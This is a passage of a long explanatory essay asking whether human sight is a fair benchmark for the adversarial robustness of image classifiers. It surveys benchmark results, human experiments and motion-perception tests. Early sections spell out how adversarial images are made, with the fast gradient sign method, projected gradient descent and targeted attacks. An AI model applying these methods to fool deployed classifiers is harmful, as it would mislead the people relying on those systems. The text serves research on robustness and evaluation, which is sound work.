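# Is human vision a fair benchmark for the robustness of machine vision?

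## What adversarial robustness is and how human sight is tested against it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "panda" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for most people to notice can make such a network return a wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps returning the right label despite such changes. People seem unaffected by the same changes, so researchers often describe the weakness as a gap between machine vision and human sight. Whether that description is fair depends partly on what the machine and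 the person were each given to look at.

### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

Let x stand for an image, written as a long list of colour values, and y for its correct label. Let f be the classifier and δ a list of changes, one for each value in x. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a δ from an agreed set of allowed changes that makes the classifier's answer wrong. In the most studied case the two conditions are:

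f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial image, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any single value may change. The attacker may alter every pixel within that limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value go up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

That is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255, which *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) calls the most popular choice. Croce and colleagues took both numbers from earlier work, which aimed for a budget small enough that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. Reusing the numbers also makes results comparable. A budget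 chosen to preserve the label may well allow changes that a person can see. It is also doubtful that the CIFAR-10 budget always preserves the label, because *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly.

Pixel distance is also a rough guide to what people notice. Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a slight rotation produces a large pixel distance although people can hardly tell the two pictures apart, while removing a few important edges produces a small distance but can change what people see. Croce and colleagues accept part of this criticism, treating resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers also disagree about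 who or what determines y, the correct label.

### How an attacker finds the change

The search relies on the same calculus that trains the network. A quantity called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. During training, the computer calculates a slope for each weight, which is how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is called the gradient, and training uses it to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes for the pixel values instead. These slopes show which direction to shift each pixel value slightly to make the network's answer worse.

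Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The three researchers attributed the success of such a crude method to the near-linearity of neural networks. If a network's score for a label were a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ, the attack would shift the score by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. Each contribution is tiny, but they all shift the score in the same direction, and even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528, which helps to explain why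 a smaller ε is enough to do damage there. One of the networks the researchers tested mislabelled 89.4% of the images made in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their best-known example, a change that people do not notice led a network to label a photograph of a panda "gibbon".

Stronger attacks take many small steps. In projected gradient descent, as Bartoldson and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts from a random δ within the budget, takes a short step in the direction of the gradient's signs, pulls any value beyond ε back to that limit, and computes the gradient again at the new point. They used ten steps of 2/255 each to make images for training, and forty steps in much of their testing.

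An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and lowers the loss for t. The one-step version replaces y with t and moves each value against its slope, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for t. The difference matters for experiments on people because observers' errors should scatter if an altered picture merely confuses them, whereas errors that favour t suggest that they respond to some of the same changes that misled the network.

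All these methods need the network's gradient, and nobody can compute one for a human brain. Experimenters therefore make an adversarial image against one or more networks and show it to people. When an image made against one system also affects another, researchers call the effect transfer. Resisting such an image is an easier test for a person than the one given to the network, because the attack was designed for a network.

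### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is adversarial training: at each round, the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked images their original labels. In symbols, the trainer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A network that resists small perturbations, usually because it was trained this way, is called a robust network. The method is slow because every round of training includes an attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

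Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly whatever allowed δ the attacker adds. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so testers run attacks and count the images the network still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack can greatly overestimate a network's robustness.

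AutoAttack is the usual answer to this problem. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the one before. The first two are forms of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically and use different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it still works where gradients are misleading. RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, scores networks with AutoAttack and lowers an entry's score when an outside attack does better. On its CIFAR-10 list, these corrections lowered one entry from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

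The organisers also exclude some kinds of classifier, including those that make random choices while processing an image. Randomness can make an attacker's gradient unreliable without making the network harder to fool in principle.

### The best scores in 2026

An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list has a robust accuracy of zero because AutoAttack finds a successful change for every test image. A robust network from 2018 reaches 44.04%. The top network in April 2026 was by Bartoldson and colleagues and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Another network had scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but stronger attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

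*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the RobustBench list. Wang, Li and colleagues had already beaten the best of them with a network of a billion weights, trained on more than a billion images from the web.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary network on the RobustBench list | 94.78% | 0.0% |
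| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Most robust network in Bunzel's collection | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest network in the ranking dated from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has since reported a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, for a randomised network that had no adversarial training, tested against a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness. The ranking excludes randomised networks, so this figure is comparable with other randomised defences, whose previous best was 71.29%, but not directly with the figures in the ranking.

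Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet without any attack. Robust networks score an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Newer models that combine vision and language can still be attacked through their image input, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They also argue that a score under one attack and one budget reveals little about performance under other conditions. The same caution applies to any comparison with people, who never face the attack used to score the network.

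### How experimenters test people

A person has no list of 1,000 labels at hand and may call a picture "some kind of bird", so most experimenters use a forced choice, in which the observer sees an image and must pick one of a few answers. With two answers, someone who guesses will be right half the time on average, which gives experimenters a baseline for measuring small effects. Over 10,000 independent two-way choices, guessing would land within about one percentage point of 50% in 19 experiments out of 20. Real answers are less independent because they come from the same people and the same images, so the true margin is wider. A weakness of forced choice is that an observer who thinks the picture shows neither option must still pick one, so a preference for "cat" over "truck" does not mean that the person sees a cat.

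Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each picture, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. To catch careless participants, the researchers mixed in easy pictures, repeated some trials and looked for answers given in under a second.

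Because people sometimes disagree with one another, no model can be expected to predict a person's answer perfectly. Experimenters estimate the best attainable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well people predict each other. Here, the majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 85 to 87% of the time. On the pictures made to set the four networks at odds with one another, the networks' average score has to be about 50%, because a choice that agrees with one network of a pair disagrees with the other. Their scores ranged from 48.6 to 51.3%. Seventeen further robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, which is better than chance but well below the 81.3% of the time that participants agreed with each other.

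Reznik and colleagues set no time limit. Other experimenters control the exposure time, which is how long the image stays on the screen, and may limit it to a small fraction of a second. Because the brain keeps processing an image after it disappears, experimenters often follow it immediately with a strong pattern, called a mask, that cuts the processing short. Exposure time and masking together determine how much the observer can do with the image, so a score from such a test means little unless both are known.

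Time matters because people take in a scene piece by piece. The gaze rests on one point for roughly a quarter of a second (a fixation), then jumps quickly to the next (a saccade). Only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, picks up fine detail, and it covers a patch of the scene about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Moving the head or body also reveals depth, because near things shift across the view faster than far things. Eye movements alone produce little of this effect, called motion parallax.

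### One frame of a panda, or a walk round it

In the panda example, the network receives one frame, and the attacker has computed δ for exactly that grid of numbers. A person at a zoo walks round the living animal. Her eyes make several fixations a second, the panda turns its head, and parallax separates it from the bamboo behind. She therefore has a long series of images, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, while the network has one x. If the network's label is "gibbon" and she says "panda", human vision may handle an image better, but she may also have had far more information. The two explanations lead to different views of what a machine should have to match, and experiments can separate them only by changing what people are allowed to do while they look.

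Three viewing conditions cover most of the range. In brief viewing, a person sees a still image for a fraction of a second, usually followed by a mask. The person has no time for a saccade to a second point, so this condition is the closest of the three to a network's processing of a single frame, although the person still draws on a lifetime of earlier seeing.

Reznik and colleagues tested people in free viewing, where a person looks at a still image for as long as she likes and can move her eyes. Each saccade brings another part of the picture onto the fovea, but the pixels, including any perturbation, stay the same. Moving her head adds little information, because everything in a flat picture lies at the same depth.

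In natural viewing, such as at a zoo, a person looks at real objects, and the person, the objects or both can move. An attacker has no pixels to adjust and would have to alter the object itself, with paint or a printed pattern, so that the change still works from other angles.

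## The view that human sight is the standard machines should meet

In a version of the panda example without the zoo, a person looks at the same flat, perturbed photograph as the network and still says "panda". Researchers who treat human sight as the standard consider this comparison enough, because the network had every pixel that she had and answered "gibbon". Their argument has five steps.

1. When a photograph changes by no more than a small perturbation budget, people go on giving it the right label.
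2. An ordinary network gives the altered photograph a wrong label, often one that the attacker chose in advance.
3. The person and the network receive the same pixels, so the difference lies in what each does with them.
4. The network has therefore learned a different function from the one people use, even if the two agree on nearly every ordinary picture.
5. The brain computes a function without this weakness, so such a function exists, and a machine could in principle compute it too.

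Step 1 is slightly too strong, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people misclassify about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. But the argument only requires that people do far better than ordinary networks.

The "function" in step 4 is a rule that assigns a label to every possible picture. People use such a rule without effort, but nobody can write it down, so engineers teach it to a network with labelled pictures. The trained network usually agrees with people on new photographs of the same kinds of object, so it is odd that it fails so badly on pictures that look no different.

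The reason is that a picture can change in so many directions. Suppose again that a network's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with positive and negative weights all of the same size. If the pixel values go up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift in the score is smaller than the attacker's by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail when someone searches for the worst change. Ordinary test pictures can show how often two functions agree, but they show very little about how close the nearest picture is on which the functions disagree.

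Step 5 matters most to engineers. Some researchers have argued that a network must give up accuracy on ordinary pictures to gain robustness, and the robust networks in Bunzel's comparison do lose accuracy. Borji answers that human vision is "the existing proof that both are achievable at the same time". He blames the trade-off on current network designs and wants researchers to look for very different ones. He thinks the feature most likely to be missing is feedback, in which later stages of the brain's visual system send signals back to earlier ones.

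That conclusion goes further than the proof supports. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that any network with feedback loops, run for a finite time, can be converted into one without loops by laying out the repeated steps as a longer chain. The new network computes the same function, though it may be impractically large. The brain shows that a robust function exists, but not that present designs are unable to compute it, or that training on labelled still pictures will ever find it.

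### The shrinking lead on ordinary distortions

If people have the better function in general, they should still outperform machines when blur, noise or a change of style degrades a picture. Nobody designs these distortions to fool a particular network, so people and machines face the same test. For that reason, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, consider such distortions particularly well suited to comparing machines with people.

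A few years earlier, people had a large lead over machines. In experiments that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, people choosing among 16 categories were still right 50 to 60% of the time under heavy noise, while all three networks tested were right about 6% of the time, which is close to guessing. Training a network on one kind of distortion made it better than people at handling that kind but hardly helped with the others.

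Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 networks and 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, low-contrast photographs and photographs restyled as paintings. Ninety people made 85,120 choices in a laboratory, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds before a mask replaced it. The best networks were now more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People kept their lead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. The strongest networks had learned from between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with about one million for a standard ImageNet network. The researchers accept that the short exposure may have lowered people's scores.

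Equal accuracy can hide very different mistakes, so the team also measured error consistency, which is the extent to which two observers fail on the same pictures:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share on which this would happen by chance, given each observer's accuracy. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time have e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ counts only their agreement beyond 90.5% of the pictures. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. Even for the best networks, error consistency with people was only about half that between people. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the sets, but not on the 12 where networks had overtaken people.

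These results support step 4, because a network that fails on different pictures than people do is evidently using a different function. But they also make it harder to treat human vision as the highest standard, since the network's function was often more accurate.

Training sets from the web already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, so a network that copes with blur may simply have been trained on it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions unlikely to occur online. One replaces the tiles of a picture with small pictures of similar colour. Another redraws the picture in bent vertical lines that keep its colours but break up its contours. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, much longer than in the 2021 experiment. The best of 58 models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and far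 outperformed the best person on the other three, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on such tests now indicates less human-like vision, probably because models also use cues such as the background.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in how such results are usually pooled. Blur and contrast settings may differ greatly in difficulty, and at some settings people are only guessing, so their errors carry no information. The team rescaled each distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy and excluded the settings where people were only guessing. Models that combine vision and language then came closest to human errors most consistently. Convolutional networks,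 an older design that passes small filters across the picture, resembled people fairly well under mild distortion but hardly at all under severe distortion. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another. The study reused the human answers from 2021, so it refines the earlier finding but does not replicate it on new observers.

The newest evidence concerns clean pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions to 18 leading language models, many of which can also take images. The questions are meant to be easy for people; one asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to get a question and its close variants right every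 time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

That is a weakness in ordinary vision, with no attacker involved. The result does not show a general failure rate, however, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five test models had already got wrong. Questions chosen because some people had got them wrong would make people look worse too.

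### The crocodile conjecture

People, then, no longer set the upper limit for accuracy on degraded photographs. The case for human sight as the standard now rests mainly on tiny image changes chosen to cause errors, and Wichmann and Geirhos have stated that part of the case in a form that an experiment could refute.

They start with a photograph of some bananas. By choosing the perturbation, an attacker can make ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, label it "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile". No pixel value needs to change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 1% of the range, or about two and a half steps out of 255, which is below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The crocodile conjecture is that no perturbation within this limit will make people classify the bananas as a crocodile. If h(x) is the label a person gives to picture x, the claim is that there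 is no δ for which

h(x + δ) = crocodile, and |δᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for every value i.

The bananas stand for any picture and the crocodile for any other category. Wichmann and Geirhos concede that "strictly speaking the answer is unknown", but they think it exceedingly unlikely that adversarial images exist for people.

Supporters of this view argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that a 1% change to an image cannot move an outline very far. When people saw a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, they nearly always answered "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet classified such images by the skin 57 to 83% of the time, depending on their design. Adversarial training also makes networks rely more on shape, and among the five robust networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, those trained more strongly relied on it more. But shape cannot fully explain human robustness, because those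 same networks became worse at handling random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

Wichmann and Geirhos write that they would love someone to prove them wrong, and they specify how. The observer must make a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", look for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and have the picture fall on the fovea. The budget must be 0.01. These conditions exclude errors caused by a bad view, so Wichmann and Geirhos do not accept as counterexamples experiments that used about 63 milliseconds and pairs such as cat and dog. They leave open how many people must answer "crocodile". A majority seems the natural threshold, because a rise from one answer in a hundred to three would show some influence on people without changing what they take the picture to be.

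By the same strict standard, hard photographs, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions are not adversarial images. Everyone makes mistakes on hard photographs. An ambiguous picture can be seen in more than one way, like the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit. Visual illusions depend on a special arrangement, such as the wire cube that seems to flip between two orientations. In each case the difficulty comes from the particular picture. An attacker, by contrast, can start from almost any photograph that an ordinary network classifies correctly, however plain, and get the network to give it almost any label.

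People who want to play down the weakness of machine vision often bring up illusions, and Borji has several answers. He grants that human vision fails under extreme rotation, scaling or blur, but says it is still much more robust than machines at recognising objects. He sees illusions as a minor side effect of a system that evolved to avoid deadly mistakes. For example, it judges contrast well but the exact brightness of a point badly. He also notes that an illusion takes skill and effort to make, whereas one step along a gradient produces an adversarial image. That is true, but it is weaker support than it looks, because an artist who wants to fool the eye has no gradient to follow.

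### Whether anyone has really attacked a person

The most serious objection to the argument is that people and machines have not faced the same attack. An attacker can use a network's gradient but not a brain's. People's answers also vary between occasions and depend on what they saw before, so the usual search methods do not work on them, as Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge. Experimenters have mostly shown people images "created without the human visual system in mind", to quote *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018).

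Tests of human robustness are weak by the standards RobustBench applies to networks, because no one has attacked a person's vision using the gradients of that person's own visual system. People's measured robustness is therefore only an upper bound on their true robustness, and perhaps a loose one.

A fairer comparison tests a second network and a person on an adversarial image made against a first network, so the image was optimized against neither of them. Geirhos and colleagues note that adversarial images typically transfer very well between networks, yet people generally still label them correctly. Unequal access therefore cannot explain the whole difference. It may still explain some of it, because two networks trained on similar pictures tend to pick up the same unreliable cues. A person who does not rely on those cues will resist the image, but human vision could still have different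 weak points.

Defenders of the human standard reply that human vision has no such weak points, and that even full access to a brain would not reveal any. They rely mainly on the argument from shape. It is a reasonable argument about how people recognise things, but it does not prove that the weak points are absent, since the vulnerability of networks was not obvious either until someone used their gradients to find it.

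Experimenters could in principle search for attacks on human vision by testing people directly, since some attacks use only a system's answers, but the search would take a great many trials. Suppose an experimenter changed one pixel value at a time and used 10,000 forced choices to measure each effect to within about one percentage point. A picture with 150,528 values would need about 1.5 billion choices, or nearly 48 years at one a second, and the effect of a single value would almost certainly still be too small to detect. More efficient methods change many values at once and need fewer trials, but human answers are still slow and noisy.

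A more practical approach is to use the gradient of something that resembles human vision. Experimenters have already used robust networks to make perturbations that change what people report, though these were much larger than the conjecture allows. Others have used recordings from monkeys' brains to judge how sensitive biological vision is. The low error consistency between people and machines limits this approach, because if a network fails on different pictures from people, its gradient is probably a poor guide to theirs. As models come to predict human answers better, attacks made with them should become better tests of people. If the perturbation needed to make people see a banana as a crocodile then keeps shrinking towards 1%, the objection will have been right. If it levels off far above 1% while the models keep improving, the conjecture will look much safer, although a single successful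 picture would still refute it.

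## The view that the comparison is unfair because people see a moving world

Researchers who find the usual comparison unfair argue that people mostly recognise solid objects while they or the objects are moving, so they have more evidence than a network given a single frame.

Geometry supports this view, because a single image fixes the direction of every visible point but not its distance, so countless arrangements of surfaces could have produced it. A second view from another position rules most of them out. Extra views also reduce the effect of random mistakes. A viewer who misjudges any single view 20% of the time would be wrong only about 6% of the time if she went by the majority of five views and her errors were independent. The real gain is smaller because views taken moments apart resemble one another, but a network given one frame gets no gain.

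Movement is only one difference between how people and networks take in a picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes differences in the eye, eye movements and the brain's wiring. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) adds differences in attention and learning.

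| Difference | Ordinary image classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Equally sharp across the whole image | Sharp at the fovea, increasingly blurred away from it |
| Eye movements | One fixed image | Several fixations a second, at points the viewer selects |
| Processing | Usually one pass from pixels to label | Many times more feedback connections than forward ones |
| Attention | Whole image at once | A bottleneck that lets through only part of the scene |
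| Learning | Still photographs that people chose and framed | Years of moving, three-dimensional scenes, along with the other senses |

Blurred peripheral vision and limited attention put people at a disadvantage, at least on ordinary pictures. They may protect people from adversarial images, though, because the eye cannot pick up fine changes far from the point it is looking at. Elsayed and colleagues also note that the change in the famous panda example is smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. Anyone who opened such a file would see the original panda, so their answer would not be evidence of how the brain handles the perturbation. Perturbations of up to 4/255 or 8/255 can be displayed on a screen, so this objection applies only to the very smallest ones.

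### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing a distinction that psychologists use to compare minds that cannot take the same test. The distinction is between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Poor eyesight, clumsy hands or an awkward answer sheet may make performance fall short of competence.

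Babies, for example, drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them an object that seemed to float, they stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. This suggests that they had expected the floating object to fall, and that their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Allowing for such limits can also confirm that a difference is real. A chimpanzee cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one among people and taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

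Firestone applies the same reasoning to machines and suggests putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Elsayed and colleagues did the first by placing a model of the retina's blur in front of their networks. An attacker then needed changes that survived the blur to make the networks label a cat as a dog, and those changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people. Matching the task to the machine removed a different gap between people and networks. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. But the experimenters had selected those patches using human answers, and when other researchers selected patches using a network's answers, the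 network's accuracy dropped sharply too.

One gap remained when Firestone allowed for all of this. Nine convolutional networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurring the networks' input would not help them, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

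*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for an opposite error, scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what people can do. Judging a classifier that sees one frame against a visitor who has walked around the panda would be a clear case. But this difference in viewing does not automatically excuse the classifier's errors. If a network fails only because it lacks further views, it should improve when it gets them. Whether it does depends on what the views contain and whether the network can combine them.

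### What movement adds

Parallax gives the simplest benefit, depth. When a viewer moves her head a distance m sideways, the direction of an object at distance D changes by about m/D. Two objects at distances D₁ and D₂ therefore shift against each other by

m × (1/D₁ − 1/D₂).

If the zoo visitor moves her head 10 cm, with the panda 3 metres away and the bamboo 4 metres away, the panda shifts against the bamboo by 0.0083 radians. That is about half a degree, roughly the width of the full moon, and easy to see. Brian Rogers and Maureen Graham isolated this cue in 1979. Their observers looked with one eye at a screen of random dots, which appeared flat when nothing moved. When an observer moved their head from side to side, the dots shifted as points on a ridged surface would, and the observer saw ridges and troughs.

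A turning object reveals its shape even to someone who sits still. In 1953 Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell rotated solid blocks and bent wires behind a translucent screen, so that observers saw only the shadows. The shadows looked flat when they were still, but like solid objects turning in space when they changed. Shimon Ullman later proved that if an object is rigid, three views of four points that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine its shape, apart from a mirror-image ambiguity, which is why the turning shadow can seem to reverse direction.

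Motion also helps people recognise bodies that bend. Gunnar Johansson (1973) filmed actors in the dark with about a dozen points of light on their main joints. A single frame looked like a meaningless scatter of dots, but as soon as the film ran, observers saw a person walking. In a later experiment, a fifth of a second of film, less than a typical fixation, was enough, so motion can add a great deal even when people look only briefly.

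A camouflaged animal becomes visible when it moves because its markings move together and the background does not move with them. In 1974, Oliver Braddick reproduced this effect with two frames of random dots. Neither frame contained a visible shape, but the dots inside a hidden rectangle shifted sideways together between frames. Observers could tell whether the rectangle was upright or on its side if the shift was no more than about a quarter of a degree of visual angle.

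The eye drifts slightly even when a person's gaze is steady. In 2007, Michele Rucci and colleagues cancelled this drift by tracking the eye and moving the picture with it. Observers were then worse at judging the tilt of fine stripes, but not coarse ones. The drift moves fine detail across the retina's receptors, so each receptor gets a changing signal.

Wallach's and Johansson's observers stayed seated while the display changed. The changing view helped them, and a camera can supply one to a machine too.

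### Video with nothing visible in a single frame

Several teams have tested whether machines can use motion to recognize things. For *Time Blindness* (2025), Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues made 451 videos of black and white specks. In most, the specks inside the outline of a word or object drift one way while those outside drift the opposite way, and the outline disappears if the video stops. Six people identified the content about 98% of the time. Every video-language model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 0%. The answers were free text, so lucky guesses were unlikely.

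Many video models process only a few frames from each second, but this alone does not explain the failure of the four models in this part of the test, which still scored zero at 30 frames a second. Frame rate did affect people. When the researchers lowered it, human accuracy stayed at about 95% at 20 frames a second, but dropped to 59% at ten and zero at one.

Another test showed that GPT-4o could not extract the outlines from the motion itself but could recognise many of them once they were drawn. The researchers used an ordinary computer program to measure the motion between frames, then drew the edges of the moving regions onto the pictures. GPT-4o's score rose from 0 to 59%, although it barely improved on videos of moving scenes. Upadhyay and colleagues blame the models' design, noting that two models still failed after extra training on 400 of the videos. That is a small number for such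 training, so the failure does not prove that the design rules out the skill. As evidence that machines can acquire it, the team cites a model of the brain's motion-sensing cells that matched people at picking out moving groups of dots, a task on which 40 deep networks built to measure motion had failed.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned modern versions of the classic displays into a test for telling people from web bots. Each three-second video has six possible answers, so guessing scores 16.7%. Thirty people took the test, along with models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most versions hid the target against a background of moving dots, and a control version left the background out.

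| What the dots form | People, with background | Best model, with background | Best model, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short strings of text | 100% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Rotating objects | 100% | 24.5% | 78.5% |
| People as points of light | 98.8% | 23.0% | 33.2% |

Averaged over all three displays, the models scored between 13.8% and 20.9% with the background present. The figures for the best model slightly overstate its ability, because the highest of many near-chance scores is partly luck. The last row shows the largest gap in understanding, because the models could seldom recognise Johansson's walking figures even with nothing hiding them. The test was still somewhat unfair, since the version that fed video directly to the models gave them ten frames a second, a rate that greatly reduced people's accuracy in the *Time Blindness* experiment. Those people still got 59% right,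 though on different displays, with no list of answers to choose from.

Models may also fail to detect that the viewpoint is moving. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified which of six ways a camera had moved 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, where guessing would give 16.7%. A machine that cannot identify how its camera moved will have difficulty using parallax, which depends on relating shifts in the image to the viewer's movement.

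Video models make some use of time. In *TimeBlind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 46.3% on a strict measure on which guessing would score 6.3%. Its score fell to 3.0% when the experimenters shuffled the frames, so it had evidently used their order. *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* reports that people judge an object's position and size more accurately when it moves. Several video networks also benefited from the motion, while networks that process single images did not.

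These results weaken a simple version of the unfairness claim. Giving a machine more frames makes the test fairer, and some models benefit, but many current models cannot extract as much from the same frames as a person can. On displays of this kind, people outperform those models at least partly because they are better at using the same input.

### When movement fails to correct a mistake

The Ames room, which the American scientist Adelbert Ames built in the 1940s, shows how much a single viewpoint can hide. Its back wall slants so that one corner is much farther from the viewer than the other, and its windows and floor tiles are distorted to hide the slant. To a viewer looking through a peephole with one eye, the room looks rectangular, and two people of equal height standing in the two corners look like a giant and a dwarf. When the viewer leaves the peephole and walks around, parallax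 and the use of both eyes reveal the slant, and the illusion mostly disappears.

Critics of the usual comparison see a person looking through a peephole into the distorted room as working under a machine's conditions, because she has one view, somebody has designed the scene for exactly that view, and she makes a gross mistake. But the resemblance is incomplete, because her mistake comes from missing evidence. A rectangular room would produce the same image from the peephole, so she can't tell from the image which room is there. An adversarial photograph of a panda still contains ample evidence of a panda, as people show by recognising it. A network that answers "gibbon" has misused that evidence, and one more view might or might not correct the mistake.

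The hollow-face illusion shows that more views may not correct a person's mistake either. The inside of a mask, seen from a few metres away, looks like a normal face with the nose sticking out. It can keep looking that way as the viewer walks past, even though parallax now supplies the correct depth.

The geometry explains what people see instead. Suppose the viewer moves a small distance m to the right of a mask at distance D. The nose of a hollow mask lies farther away than the rim, so it shifts to the right against the rim. A nose that stuck out from a stationary face would shift to the left by about the same amount. The actual shift fits a protruding nose only if the face turns towards the viewer as she moves, through an angle of about

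θ = 2m/D.

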